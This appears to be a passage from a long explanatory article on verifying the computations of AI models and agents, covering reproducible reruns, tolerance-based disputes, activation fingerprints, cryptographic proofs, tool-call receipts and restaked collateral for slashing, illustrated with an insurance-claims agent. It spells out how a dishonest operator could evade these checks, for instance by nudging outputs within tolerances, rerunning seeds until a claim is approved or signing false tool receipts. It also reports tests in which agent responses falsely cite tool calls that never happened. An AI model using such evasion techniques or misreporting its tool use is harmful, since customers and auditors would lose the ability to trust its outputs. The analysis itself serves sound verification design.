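Beyond that point, checking makes fines more likely. If 85% of reruns differed, which is within the range Cooper and colleagues measured across chips, a verifier who checked every claim would be fined on 8.1% of claims, compared with 5% for one who checked none.

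Hashing a different result doesn't easily solve this problem. A final "approve" or "reject" seldom differs between honest runs, but a verifier could easily guess it. A hash of every step is hard to guess, but an honest rerun would rarely match it. A verifier who copied the operator's trace would match every time, so the fines would fall on the verifiers who did the work themselves.

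## Can a model's computation be checked when reruns differ?

A designer can handle mismatches that occur without cheating by forcing every rerun to give identical output, by accepting small numerical differences, or by checking the computation without rerunning it. Working prototypes exist for a single call to a language model. An agent makes many such calls and acts on the outside world between them, so checking a whole run requires more than checking a single call.

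### Making every rerun identical

EigenAI controls everything that could change the order of the arithmetic. Each request specifies the model, the software package, the chip type, the driver version, the sampling rule and the random seed. Alves and colleagues also wrote their own kernels, which divide each sum among the chip's processors the same way every time and combine the partial sums in a fixed order. Faulty memory changed some outputs during testing, so operators must also switch on error correction.

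Alves and colleagues tested the system with 1,000 prompts on two separate machines with Nvidia H100 chips. Over 10,000 runs, the model always produced identical scores and text for the same prompt. Changing the batch size by 20% or running other work on the same chips made no difference. The controls added about 1.8% to the response time.

That 1.8% probably understates the full overhead. Alves and colleagues measured it with eight requests in a batch, but EigenCloud's documentation for the service, *EigenAI Overview*, describes running each request alone. Servers normally batch requests because a chip can process several together more efficiently than one at a time.

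The benefit is that honest operators lose almost nothing to false alarms. In the insurance example, an honest operator loses at least $268 per claim with a 5% false alarm rate and a 10% audit rate. If honest reruns always match, that loss disappears, and a large bond costs the operator only the interest on it.

After each run, the operator encrypts the request and the output, stores them on a public data network, and signs a receipt containing a hash of each. The receipt prevents the operator from changing its story later. During the challenge window, anyone can then ask for one of two checks:

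- **A light audit.** A few randomly chosen verifiers rerun the request, perhaps for a small bounty. They cannot slash anyone. The purpose is to maintain some chance of inspection at all times.
- **A full challenge.** The network draws a committee of verifiers, weighted by stake. Each member reruns the request and votes on whether the output matches byte for byte.

In a full challenge, the rerun takes place inside an enclave, a sealed part of a chip whose contents the machine's owner cannot read. Several parties each hold a piece of the decryption key and release it only to an enclave running the approved program. Verifiers could therefore check a claim that depends on a medical file without seeing the file, which they cannot do in an ordinary rollup dispute.

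One honest rerun is enough to detect fraud but not to prove it to the network. On a rollup, a lone challenger can win a dispute because Ethereum executes the disputed step itself. Ethereum can't run EigenAI's kernels, so the committee has to vote, and Alves and colleagues assume that honest members hold at least two-thirds of the committee's stake.

The operator keeps its bond only if at least two-thirds of the committee report a match. In a committee of nine with equal votes, six dishonest members could approve a false result, but just four could get an honest operator slashed. The other five would have reproduced the operator's output exactly, but the operator needs six matches. The committee shares in slashed bonds, so the four would also have a motive.

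Exact reruns do not remove the need for frequent checks either. Alves and colleagues argue that cheating loses money at "any reasonable challenge probability". But they use the same formula as for random audits, so deterring a false insurance settlement would still take an 83% chance of a challenge. One of their charts instead divides the operator's gain by the slashed amount, which would give an impossible threshold of 500%.

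It is also unclear how much of the slashing system has been built. EigenCloud wrote in its announcement that EigenAI was "live on mainnet today" and described slashing in the present tense. But its April 2026 documentation offered access on request and listed verification under a roadmap. In the early phase then under way, EigenCloud would publish its software so that anyone with an H100 could repeat a request. For the general release, it aimed to add a service through which independent parties rerun requests and vouch for the results. The page did not mention slashing. In April 2026, customers could get reproducible answers, but the paid verifiers and the penalties were apparently still plans.

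### Accepting small differences

Operators and verifiers who use different chips need a test that tolerates rounding differences. TAO keeps the structure of a rollup dispute but allows small differences in each result. It treats a model as a network of several thousand mathematical operations, such as matrix multiplications, and gives each one its own tolerance. To set the tolerances, Yao and colleagues ran each model with 50 inputs on four types of Nvidia chip, recorded the largest differences between chips, and tripled them.

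A verifier whose rerun differs by more than the tolerance can open a dispute:

1. The operator divides the network into parts and posts hashes of what goes into and comes out of each.
2. The verifier recomputes the parts in order and picks the first one whose output is outside the tolerance.
3. They repeat this on the chosen part until a single operation is left. This takes 11 to 13 rounds if they halve the network each time, or about three if they divide it into twelve.
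4. A referee checks that one operation.

For a long text, the two sides would first find the earliest disputed token, then the disputed operation in the computation that produced it. In tests on four models, a dispute required the verifier to do 0.39 to 1.24 times as much computation as one pass through the model. Undisputed runs took 0.3% longer than normal.

The check in step 4 can use mathematics alone. Rounding a number once in the 32-bit format changes it by at most a fraction u = 2⁻²⁴. Adding n numbers involves n − 1 roundings, so the total error is at most

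γ(|x₁| + … + |xₙ|), where γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u).

For 4,096 numbers, γ is about 0.024%. In practice, some errors push the sum up and others push it down. If they are random and independent, the overall error stays within about 4u√(n − 1) times the same total with 99.93% probability, which is a limit 16 times tighter in this example. TAO uses this tighter limit, and an operator whose result falls outside it loses without a vote.

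A result within the theoretical limit may still be false, because real differences between chips are much smaller. For language models, the measured tolerances are 100 to 1,000 times tighter. The verifier can therefore ask a committee to repeat the operation and vote using the measured tolerances. This again requires an honest majority, but each member runs only one operation instead of a whole model.

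TAO also has committees that audit randomly selected results, and their pay could bias them. Members receive a fee if they clear the operator and a share of the slashed bond if they convict. If five members split half of the $1,000 bond, each would get $100 for convicting the operator and perhaps a few dollars for clearing it.

In 1,000 honest runs per model, TAO raised no false alarms. At 95% confidence, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. With a 10% audit rate and a $5,000 prize, that would cost an honest operator about $14 per claim, more than its fee. The tests also used 32-bit arithmetic. The 16-bit formats common in language models round much more coarsely, so their tolerances would have to be wider.

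### Measuring suspicion over many tokens

Token-DiFR, one of two tests by Karvonen and colleagues, checks only the text. The verifier reads the operator's answer in a single pass and works out, at each position, which token it would have chosen given the same preceding text and random seed. One different token doesn't affect the comparisons after it, as it would in a full rerun, where the verifier writes its own answer.

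Each token gets a score:

δ = (verifier's value for its own choice) − (verifier's value for the operator's choice).

The values are the model's scores plus the random noise that the seed determines. If the verifier and the operator choose the same token, δ is zero. It is small in a near-tie and large if the model would hardly ever have picked the operator's token. The verifier caps the largest values of δ, averages the rest over many tokens, and compares the average with those of known honest runs.

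The test works well against operators who save money by quantizing a model, which means storing its numbers with fewer digits. Karvonen and colleagues measured the test's accuracy by AUC, a score where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. They included only settings that flag at most 1% of honest batches. For a model quantized to 4 bits, the AUC exceeded 0.999 within 300 tokens. Subtler ways of saving money, such as compressing only the model's memory of the text so far, took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

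Activation-DiFR needs much less text because it compares activations, the internal numbers from which the model computes each token. The operator saves a short fingerprint of them as the model runs. The verifier then computes its own fingerprints and measures how far they are from the operator's. This detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens. The fingerprints often take up less than one byte per token, but the hardest test required up to 30 bytes.

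The fingerprints show that the right model processed the text, but not that it wrote the text. An operator could write the answer "approve", run the correct model over it, and submit perfect fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend using both tests when the stakes are high.

Someone also has to decide which differences are acceptable in an honest run. One widely used software package, running the right model at full precision, produced differences about as large as those from compressing the model's memory. Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main set of honest runs. An operator who used that package in good faith could fail the test.

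VeriLLM also compares activations, but pays several verifiers to do it. Each verifier processes the finished text and posts a hash of its own activations. It receives the operator's numbers only after posting the hash, and a random draw then decides which of its own values it must reveal. A verifier that skipped the work would have no suitable values to reveal.

In one comparison, Wang and colleagues ran the same model on an Apple chip and an Nvidia chip. Of 3,584 activations, 1,240 were identical and nearly all the others were close. When the Nvidia machine ran a quantized version instead, only 29 were identical. With the thresholds Wang and colleagues chose, the test detected 99.85% of attacks and flagged 1.9% of honest runs. Making one threshold stricter raised detection to 99.97% and false alarms to 5.2%.

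Whether 1.9% is tolerable depends on how much a cheat can gain. If 10% of jobs are audited, an honest operator would lose at least 17 cents per job when cheating could save at most the $10 fee, but $87 when cheating could earn $5,000. VeriLLM is designed to check every job, which makes the loss much smaller but requires cheap checks.

Checking an answer takes less computation than producing it, but estimates of how much less vary. Wang and colleagues based their 1% estimate on the prompt's share of the whole text, but a verifier has to process the answer as well. In their timings, a verifier took 33 milliseconds to check an answer that took 1,278 milliseconds to produce, or 2.6% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues report that reading a text is often three to five times as efficient as generating it, which would put a check at 20% to 33% of the computation.

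### Paying verifiers who agree

VeriLLM groups verifiers whose results are close together. If one group contains more than half of the verifiers, each member earns 6 units and every other verifier loses 2. The operator also earns 6 if its result is close to that group's and loses 2 otherwise.

A rejected operator can pay 8 units for a second vote by a larger committee. If the operator wins, it gets the 8 back and earns its 6. If it loses, it loses 10 in total. Appealing is better than accepting the loss of 2 only if the chance of winning exceeds one-half, so the rule should encourage honest operators to appeal and discourage dishonest ones.

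This works if enough verifiers are honest. Let r be the share of honest verifiers, and μ the chance that an honest result falls outside the tolerance because of rounding. An honest operator's result is inside with probability 1 − μ, and a randomly chosen verifier is both honest and inside with probability r(1 − μ). Wang and colleagues show that an honest operator wins more often than not if the product of the two exceeds one-half:

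r > 1 / (2(1 − μ)²).

Their formula for the second vote gives the number of verifiers that guarantees a correct verdict 99% of the time.

| Honest results outside the tolerance (μ) | Honest verifiers needed | Size of second committee if 80% are honest |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | more than 50% | 26 |
| 5% | more than 55% | 35 |
| 10% | more than 62% | 48 |
| 20% | more than 78% | 118 |

If μ is above about 29%, no share of honest verifiers is enough. Below that, disputes are still expensive to settle when the honest share is close to the minimum. With μ at 5% and 60% of verifiers honest, the second committee would need about 470 members. At $2 per check, settling a dispute over a $1,000 bond would cost about $940.

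"Honest" here means that a verifier always does the work, regardless of pay. Verifiers who care only about income might all run the same quantized model to save money. Their results would be similar, so the system would reward them for agreeing.

### What a cheat could gain inside the tolerance

When an operator swaps in a smaller model, almost every internal number changes, so these tests have plenty to detect. They may have much less to detect when an operator wants one inflated claim approved, since changing a single word could be enough.

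Yao and colleagues tested this kind of attack on three models. Their attacker knew the model and the tolerances, and could nudge the result of every operation to try to make the model choose a different word or category. No attack succeeded under the measured tolerances, even when they were three times wider. Up to 2.4% of attacks on the language model Qwen3-8B succeeded under TAO's theoretical limits alone, which is why the design includes a committee.

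However, Yao and colleagues drew the target words at random from the whole vocabulary, so the targets were unlikely ones. Their results imply that on Qwen3-8B a typical target started 18 to 26 points behind the leading word in the model's scores. The failed attacks closed that gap by about 0.8 points on average, or about 2 with the wider tolerances. A lead of 0.8 points makes one word about twice as likely as another, and a lead of 2 points about seven times as likely. If an attacker could shift the scores as far on an insurance claim, it could turn a rejection into an approval whenever the scores only moderately favored rejection.

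Yao and colleagues argue that a targeted attack costs more than it earns, but they count only the operator's payment for the job as earnings, which is $10 in the insurance example. An operator who stands to gain $5,000 could afford to spend hundreds of dollars searching for the right nudges.

They also suggest a fixed rule for near-ties, such as always taking the word that comes first alphabetically. This would take the choice away from the operator. But it would also create a new cutoff for what counts as a near-tie, and honest runs on two chips could put the same pair of words on different sides of it.

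Token-DiFR leaves room for a different kind of manipulation. If honest machines agree on 98% of tokens, they differ at about 200 positions in a run of 10,000 tokens, usually with two or three acceptable choices at each. An operator might pick whichever choice leads toward approval. Karvonen and colleagues tested for wrong settings and software bugs, not for an operator who steers a long run toward a chosen decision.

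Averaging also hides rare fraud. Karvonen and colleagues note that a test on 5,000 to 10,000 tokens assesses the batch as a whole, not each answer in it. If an operator forced the word "approve" into one claim out of 250, the average would hardly change. A verifier could separately check the word that states the decision, since a large gap there would be suspicious on its own. The operator could then cheat only on claims where the model was nearly undecided, or by tampering earlier in the text.

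### Checking without a rerun

With secure hardware, nobody has to repeat the computation, so rounding differences between runs do not matter. The operator runs the model inside an enclave. The chip measures which program is loaded and signs a certificate for that run with a key from its manufacturer, and the customer checks the signature.

The customer has to trust the chip manufacturer instead. Yao and colleagues object that enclaves have limited memory and computing power, and that an attacker may be able to extract secrets by measuring a chip's power use. Wang and colleagues warn that the timing of memory access may also reveal secrets. An attacker who obtained a chip's signing key could produce a genuine-looking certificate for any output.

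A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trust in a manufacturer. The operator translates the computation into equations and produces a short proof that the computation satisfied all of them. The customer can check the proof without repeating the computation or seeing the model's weights, the learned numbers that define it. This matters when a model's owner keeps the weights secret, because EigenAI, TAO, DiFR and VeriLLM all need verifiers who can run the model themselves.

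The obstacle is the time and memory needed to produce the proof. According to Arbitrum Foundation, proving one query to Llama-2-7B, a fairly small language model, takes 388 seconds, and checking the 183-kilobyte proof takes 2.36 seconds. For a model about twice that size, Karvonen and colleagues cite 803 seconds of proving for one pass, plus 986 seconds of preparation. If every token needed its own proof, a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days to prove, after 23 days of preparation. Yao and colleagues report that some systems need up to a terabyte of memory, and that most convert the model to whole-number arithmetic, as opML does. Basu's *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) reports that a newer system designed for agents still takes minutes per query.

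Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, reduced the proving time from minutes to milliseconds by giving up certainty. Several of them work at Offchain Labs, the company behind Arbitrum. Their method has four steps:

1. The operator publishes a hash that commits it to the model's weights.
2. For each query, it also commits to all the internal values that the model computed.
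3. The customer picks a random path through the network, from the output back to the input.
4. The operator reveals the values along that path, and the customer checks that each one follows from the values feeding into it.

A single path covers a tiny part of the network, but a substitute model is still likely to fail on a random path. The method relies on a statistical tendency for models that behave differently to also differ widely in their internal values. Arbitrum Foundation reports that forgers failed on millions of tested paths, including when they tried to reconstruct plausible internal values from the output. This is good evidence that the method resists the attacks the researchers thought of, but it doesn't prove mathematically that every attack would fail.

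Arbitrum Foundation also points out that the chance of detection grows with repeated queries. If one check caught a cheat with probability q, k independent checks would catch it with probability

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

If q were 10%, an operator who used the wrong model on 50 queries would be caught 99.5% of the time. An operator who cheated on only one claim would escape 90% of the time, unless the customer tested more paths for that claim.

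If software can check certificates and proofs for a fraction of a cent, the insurer can check every claim itself, or a contract can do so automatically. Nobody then has to pay a verifier to stay alert, so the verifier's dilemma does not arise for this part of the job.

### From one model call to a whole run

An AI insurance agent reads the policy, calls a model, looks up a price, calls the model again and orders a payment. To check either model call, a verifier needs that call's exact input, including any replies from websites and other tools.

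The operator can record those replies, and with two of the methods above, the verifier needs only the recorded ones. Under EigenAI, the model repeats its requests exactly when rerun. Under Token-DiFR, the verifier reads the requests from the recorded text instead of generating new ones. EigenAI's requests can already include a hash of documents and tool replies, but Alves and colleagues list signed logs of outside calls as future work.

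Basu describes a system of signed receipts for tool calls. When the model requests a tool call, such as a search, the surrounding software (the runtime) carries it out and signs a receipt. The receipt records the tool's name, the time, hashes of the request and the reply, and facts such as the number of results. The model has no access to the signing key, so it can't forge a receipt for a call that did not happen.

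To test this, Basu created 1,800 example agent responses in four languages and inserted errors into 1,200 of them. The system caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened, 87.6% of wrong counts and 91.3% of false statements that a search had found nothing. Each response took less than 15 milliseconds to check. When an agent works outside the runtime and no receipts exist, the system can visit the web pages the agent cites. This caught 78.4% of invented addresses.

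These receipts protect a customer from a model's mistakes but not from a dishonest operator. In the insurance example, the operator controls the runtime and holds the signing key, so it could sign a receipt for a price that no website showed. Basu's signatures also use the same key for signing and checking, so a verifier who could check a receipt could also forge one. The insurer would need signatures from the websites and other services, or a runtime inside an enclave.

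The format also has a smaller gap. Basu writes that changing the number of results would invalidate the signature, but the signature as specified does not cover the result count. A verifier would have to recount the results from the original reply, which the signature protects through its hash.

A genuine log might also come from a run that the operator picked from several. Suppose the model would approve a doubtful claim one time in five. An operator who chooses the random seed can rerun the agent with new seeds until it approves, which takes five attempts on average, and post only that run. Every model call would pass an exact rerun, and every receipt would be real. To prevent this, the insurer would have to set the seed itself and register each claim before the agent starts work.

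A log also can't recreate the world the agent acted on. A receipt can show that a website listed oak flooring at a certain price, but not that the price was fair or that the website didn't belong to the claimant's friend. Confirming that the agent ordered a payment doesn't enable a verifier to reverse it.

A passed check therefore shows only that the stated model produced this text from the stated input, exactly or within a tolerance. The text can still be wrong because, as Basu points out, a model can correctly compute a confidently worded falsehood, and a zero-knowledge proof of that computation will be valid.

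## How much deterrence does restaked collateral buy?

Random audits cost little, but the bonds that make them work are expensive. At a 10% audit rate, a week's interest on the $45,000 bond behind each insurance claim is about $43. Restaking is meant to make such bonds cheap by using collateral that already earns income elsewhere. Owners of ether can earn income by staking it to help secure Ethereum. Restaking lets them pledge the same ether to other services for extra income, at the risk that one of them will confiscate it.

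### From the depositor to the slashing contract

The largest restaking system is EigenLayer, on which EigenCloud builds its products. Its "operators" are people who work for a service with delegated stake behind them, so they could be running an insurance agent or verifying one. The money moves in five steps:

1. A depositor puts ether or other tokens into EigenLayer and delegates them to an operator.
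2. A service sets up a group of operators, called an operator set, and gives the group its tasks.
3. The operator joins the set and allocates part of its delegated stake to it.
4. If the service decides that the operator is at fault, it calls EigenLayer's slashing function and can take up to the whole allocation.
5. After seven days, EigenLayer burns the money or sends it to a recipient.

The service decides what counts as a fault. According to EigenCloud, a service may slash for any reason and need not prove the fault on Ethereum, although EigenCloud encourages services to explain their procedures. Operators are responsible for understanding the conditions before they join. The owner of LayerZero's slashing contract, which Zellic audited, chooses which assets to slash and how much. The forum post *Risks of an in-protocol redistribution design* models a service whose governing body can slash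 anyone on its own initiative and can cancel a valid fraud proof by not forwarding it within 3.5 days.

EigenLayer's original design included a committee that could veto any slash. *There is no global veto committee on EigenLayer* explains that every service an operator joined could then slash all of its stake, so one service's bad decision could affect the others. A later redesign limited each service to slashing the stake allocated to it, and EigenLayer dropped the committee. Some central control returned in 2026. *[DRAFT] ELIP-016* proposed the seven-day delay and proposed letting a group of keyholders stop confiscated money from leaving during a security incident. EigenLayer's Protocol Council approved the change in June, according to *Protocol Council Evaluation* (mcurtis, 2026).

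At first, services could only burn what they slashed. In July 2025, the council also approved redistribution, which lets a service send slashed funds to a recipient instead. The service names the recipient when it creates the operator set and can't change it later. In the insurance example, the recipient could be a contract that pays the challenger $500 and burns the rest. But services can't redistribute ether staked directly on Ethereum or EigenLayer's own token, EIGEN, which EigenCloud reserves for faults that people can agree on but no program can prove.

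Redistribution also makes unjust slashing profitable. EigenCloud warns that someone who takes over an operator could set up a fake service, allocate depositors' money to it, and redirect that money to their own account by slashing. *Protocol Council Evaluation* (abbey, 2025) reported that the council widely saw redistribution as the most consequential change to EigenLayer so far and called it "scary but necessary".

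### What an attack costs and what it earns

The usual test of restaked security compares two sums. The cost of corruption is the stake that attackers would lose, and the profit from corruption is what they would take. Collateral deters an attack if the cost is greater than the profit. Bar-Zur and Eyal (2025), in *Elastic Restaking Networks*, write the cost as

C = Σᵥ min(σᵥ, Σₛ αᵥₛ),

where σᵥ is the total stake of attacker v and αᵥₛ is the part of it that v uses against service s. The minimum reflects the fact that nobody can lose more than they have. To be secure, a network must pass the test for every possible combination of attackers and targets.

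Suppose an operator's $1 million stake backs 1,000 insurance jobs at once. Cheating on one job would earn $5,000 and cost $1 million, so the collateral looks 200 times larger than necessary. But cheating on all 1,000 would earn $5 million and still cost only $1 million. Cheating becomes profitable when it covers more than 200 jobs.

This test assumes that attackers always keep the prize and lose the stake. In the insurance example, detection is uncertain and a detected fraud earns nothing. The $1 million stake there deters a single false settlement at any audit rate above 0.5%. Deterring 1,000 false settlements at once requires an audit rate above 80%, if the undetected claims pay out before the stake is slashed.

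Splitting the stake into 1,000 separate bonds would not help. Each bond would be $1,000, as in the original example, so deterring the operator would require an audit rate above 83%, no matter how many claims it falsified. The pooled stake is better because an operator who cheats once risks all of it. But a service that quotes the full $1 million as the security behind each job is being misleading.

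The service could instead limit the number of open jobs. With fewer than 200 open at a time, even a joint attack would cost more than it gained. But keeping 1,000 jobs open would require more than $5 million in collateral, or $5,000 per job. Restaking may make this collateral cheaper, but it does not reduce the amount needed.

The formula also assumes that the stake is the attackers' own money. On EigenLayer, most of it may belong to depositors who had no part in the fraud. If the operator owns $50,000 of the $1 million stake, a joint attack costs it $50,000 plus its future business. Ignoring future business, cheating would become profitable at the eleventh job rather than the 201st. Depositors could withdraw from an operator with a bad record, but only after learning of the fraud.

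### Splitting the stake or using it twice

Under EigenLayer's redesign, called Unique Stake, an operator divides its stake among operator sets, and the shares cannot add up to more than 100%. *The Mechanics of Allocating and Slashing Unique Stake* gives the example of an operator with 200 EIGEN, where three services can slash up to 40, 50 and 40 EIGEN respectively. If the first service slashes half of its share, the operator loses 20 EIGEN, and the other two services can still slash their full 50 and 40.

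EigenCloud's *Unique Stake* explains that an allocation belongs exclusively to one operator set. This prevents two services from counting the same dollar of collateral, but two jobs within one service can still count it. If all 1,000 insurance jobs belong to the same set, they share the same collateral, and the service has to calculate for itself whether that collateral covers them all.

Unique Stake can also leave each service with little slashable stake. Eigen Labs' *Introducing the EigenLayer Security Model* describes three operators with 100 ether each, who together allocate 30 ether to a service that decides by majority vote. If votes are weighted by allocated stake, a newcomer with 30.1 ether can outvote all three. Eigen Labs suggests also requiring a majority by total stake, so that the newcomer needs 301 ether, of which the service can slash only 30.1. Bar-Zur and Eyal think this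 adds little security, because an attacker can borrow the ether that isn't at risk and return it afterwards.

They propose elastic restaking as an alternative. An operator's allocations may add up to more than its stake, and the stake left after a slash still backs the other allocations. The table applies their cost formula to an operator with $1 million and three services. The last column assumes one service has a bug or a corrupt owner and slashes everything it can.

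| Rule | Allocation to each service | Cost of attacking one | Cost of attacking two | Cost of attacking all three | Stake left for the other two after an unjust slash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique stake | $333,000 | $333,000 | $667,000 | $1 million | $667,000 |
| Elastic | $500,000 | $500,000 | $1 million | $1 million | $500,000 |
| Full reuse | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |

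Reusing stake makes small attacks more expensive without changing the cost of the largest one, but it also increases exposure to a faulty service. Bar-Zur and Eyal found that an intermediate amount of reuse was often the most robust, and that restaking could sometimes strengthen the underlying blockchain, contrary to a common worry. Their largest comparisons use networks in which all operators and services are alike.

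Real networks are harder to assess. Bar-Zur and Eyal prove that finding a profitable attack is NP-complete, so no known method can do it quickly for every large network. An insurer could count the stake behind its own service but might not be able to tell whether a coalition could profit by attacking that service along with twenty others.

### When one loss leads to another

A network that passes the test can also fail it later. Suppose $1 million of reusable stake backs services from which attackers could steal $900,000 in total. If a software error destroys $200,000 of the stake, the remaining $800,000 is less than attackers could steal, and an attack becomes profitable. That attack destroys more stake, which may expose other services.

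Durvasula and Roughgarden showed in *Robust Restaking Networks* that a safety margin limits such cascades. If attacks always cost at least 10% more than they earn, a sudden loss of 0.1% of all stake can't grow into a total loss of more than 1.1%. In general, a margin of γ limits the total loss to (1 + 1/γ) times the initial loss. With a margin of only 1%, the same initial loss could grow about a hundredfold.

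Chitra and Pai add rewards to this model in *How much should you pay for restaking security?* Services can pay operators to move stake to where it is needed, which makes large cascades avoidable if each additional target adds less to the attacker's profit than the one before. Bar-Zur and Eyal object that operators may be unable to move stake in time, because an attacker can congest the blockchain or censor their transactions, and that the profit from each additional target need not shrink. The insurance example supports the second objection, since the thousandth false settlement pays $5,000, the same as the first.

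Losses can also arrive together without any attack. Zhang, Cho and Marmolejo-Cossío (2026), in *Collateral Architecture and Correlated Slashing in Liquid Restaking*, consider pools of deposits exposed to many services at once. If L is the total that services claim from a pool, its variance is

Var(L) = α²p(1 − p)G²[ρ + (1 − ρ)H].

- α is the share of a commitment that a slash takes.
- p is the probability of a slash.
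- G is the sum of all the pool's commitments.
- ρ is the correlation between slashes at different services.
- H measures concentration. It is 1 if everything backs one service and 1/n if n services have equal shares.

Suppose a $1 million pool backs services that each have a 1% chance of slashing everything pledged to them, with a correlation of 0.5 between slashes. If the whole pool backs one service, the standard deviation of the claims is about $99,500. Dividing the money evenly among ten services lowers it to $74,000, or to $31,000 if the slashes are independent. Pledging the full $1 million to all ten raises the standard deviation to $738,000, and if all ten slashed at once, their claims would total $10 million against a $1 million pool.

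Slashes for AI work may be strongly correlated. EigenAI requires operators and verifiers to use identical chips and software, so an update that reached the verifiers first could make many honest operators fail verification on the same day. In a simulation with strong common causes, Zhang and colleagues found that allowing more reuse of collateral multiplied depositors' rewards by 2.47, but multiplied the average claim in the worst 1% of cases by 3.77. The data were synthetic, so these figures illustrate the mechanism rather than predict losses on EigenLayer.

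### Slashing before the money leaves

All these calculations assume the stake is still there when somebody proves the fault. On EigenLayer, services can slash a deposit for only a fixed period after the depositor asks to withdraw it. A forged invoice discovered six months later may therefore cost the operator nothing.

This timing problem limits even blockchains that punish only provable faults. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024) examines when a blockchain can make an attack expensive for the attacker without also harming honest participants. If messages arrive within a known time and stakeholders stay online, a suitable design can do this as long as the attacker holds less than two-thirds of the stake. If messages can be delayed unpredictably, no design can do it once the attacker holds a third, because the attacker could cash out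 before the evidence arrives.

Those theorems concern votes on a shared ledger, where two conflicting signatures are conclusive once someone sees both. The insurer is in a weaker position because the bond must stay locked long enough for someone to find the evidence and someone else to judge it, and every extra week makes the bond more expensive.

### The record since 2025

EigenLayer took deposits for nearly two years before any service could slash them. The council's evaluation, which abbey posted on 8 April 2025, approved slashing, and Eigen Labs' *Slashing Goes Live on Mainnet* announced the launch for 17 April. The system held about $8 billion by then. People often quoted these deposits as a measure of security, but they could not deter a dishonest operator before the launch.

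Eigen Labs counted 190 services in development at the launch, 40 of them on the main network. It named LayerZero and Infura's network for blockchain access as partners trying out slashing on a test network. These numbers do not show how many services had switched slashing on. Around the same time, Chaos Labs' *EigenLayer*, a risk analysis for the deposit-pooling company ether.fi, reported that none of the services ether.fi supported had switched it on. It is unclear how many have done so since.

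Few slashings are publicly documented, and the best-known case is not a clear example of punishment. Chainza alleges in *Delegator Shield* that on 29 March 2026 a service run by EigenYields used slashing with redistribution to move about $250 million of depositors' money into its own vaults. One depositor reportedly found out 35 days later, when a withdrawal of 1.52 staked-ether tokens returned almost nothing. Chainza relied on the depositor's account and was applying for a $14,000 grant to build an alert system, so this is not independent confirmation. The account mentions no fault by the operator, so if it is accurate, the largest known slash on EigenLayer was not a penalty for bad work.

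Restaked collateral fell 81%, from a peak of $22.1 billion in August 2025 to $4.2 billion on 2 December 2026, according to DefiLlama, which tracks deposits from blockchain data. Changes in the price of ether affect these figures. The totals also include deposits that operators haven't allocated to any service, so the stake that a service could slash is smaller, perhaps much smaller.

Rewards have fallen even faster, from $19 million in January 2025 to $163,366 in November 2026. That is about 0.04% a year on the average deposit. DefiLlama also records token incentives of almost the same size, which suggests that most of the rewards came from subsidies rather than customer fees.

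### Why a service might choose mild penalties

Operators choose which services to join, and a depositor earning 0.04% a year has little reason to accept a real chance of being slashed. A 1 in 2,500 chance each year of losing the whole deposit would cancel out that income. A service that wants more stake can pay more or make slashing milder or rarer.

The payoff formula of Zhang and colleagues shows how this could mislead customers. In their model, a service divides a fixed reward R among everyone who commits stake, in proportion to the amount. If others have committed B, and a pool cares only about its average return and has plenty of capital, it adds stake x until

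RB/(B + x)² = αp.

The left side is the extra reward from one more dollar, and the right side is the expected loss on that dollar. Suppose the reward is $20,000 a year, others have committed $1 million, and an honest operator has a 1% chance each year of losing half its stake to slashing. The pool then commits $1 million of its own. If the service lowers the penalty from half the stake to a quarter, the pool commits $1.83 million.

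| Penalty | Total stake | Most the service can slash |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2 million | $1 million |
| 25% | $2.83 million | $707,000 |

The service can now advertise 41% more collateral, but the largest penalty it can impose has fallen by 29%. It would attract the same stake if it instead kept the penalty at 50% and halved the chance of a slash, for instance by requiring a nearly unanimous verdict. That might protect honest operators, but it would probably also let more cheats go unpunished.

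Customers could counter this pressure by choosing services with strict rules. They would have to read the slashing conditions and find out how often the service enforces them, which takes far more effort than comparing two collateral totals. An insurer that depends on one service has a strong reason to make that effort, but someone hiring an agent for a $10 job does not.

### A larger penalty for the same verdict

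Restaking could still make rare audits affordable. At 0.04% a year, a $45,000 bond costs about 35 cents a week instead of $43. Auditing 10% of claims adds 20 cents per claim, for a total of 55 cents, compared with $2 for checking every claim. A thousand open claims would need $45 million in bonds, or about 1% of the deposits on EigenLayer.

That price comes from a market in which depositors have seldom faced slashing. The saving disappears if they charge more than about 0.2% a year, and their price will depend on how often the service slashes honest operators. A bond that backs one claim a week faces about five audits a year. If an honest operator fails 5% of audits, as in the earlier calculations, depositors lose about a quarter of their money each year. To keep the expected loss below 0.2%, the service could raise no more than one false alarm in about 2,500 audits.

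More collateral raises the penalty for an operator who forged the plumber's invoice. It doesn't make the audits more accurate, so it equally raises the penalty for an operator whose honest rerun came out differently or whose reading of the policy a panel rejected.

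## Who decides when correctness is a matter of judgement?

A bond deters an operator only if there is a way to establish that the operator was at fault. A program can establish this from two conflicting signatures, but a dispute over the meaning of an insurance policy needs a judge, who may be careless, biased or bribed.

EigenCloud's whitepaper for its EIGEN token sorts faults by who can establish them:

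- **Objective faults.** A program can prove these from the record alone. Signing two conflicting blocks is an example.
- **Intersubjective faults.** No program can prove these, but any two reasonable, observant people would agree on them. If a price feed reports that one bitcoin costs one dollar, Ethereum has no way to look up the real price, but everybody else does.
- **Unobservable faults.** Only the victim can detect these. If several computers each hold part of a secret and pool the parts to read it, the owner may notice the leak, but outsiders can't tell whether the owner is lying.

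EigenCloud's EIGEN token does not cover unobservable or subjective faults. In a blog post that accompanied the token, EigenCloud gave a disagreement about the best restaurant in New York as an example of a purely subjective complaint.

Some facts are also hard to check later. Anyone can look up last month's bitcoin price, but only people who were watching at the time know whether a computer withheld data. If the insurance agent relied on a website's price for oak flooring and the site has since changed, a verifier who arrives a week later may be unable to confirm that price.

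The whitepaper lists running a particular piece of AI code among the intersubjective cases, describing it as an objective fault for which slashing conditions are hard to write. The boundary between objective and intersubjective faults therefore depends partly on engineering. opML uses whole-number arithmetic so that Ethereum can check a single step of a model's computation, which makes a false step an objective fault. If the same model runs on ordinary software, people who can rerun it have to decide whether the result was correct.

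The complaints an insurer might make about its agent fall all along this scale:

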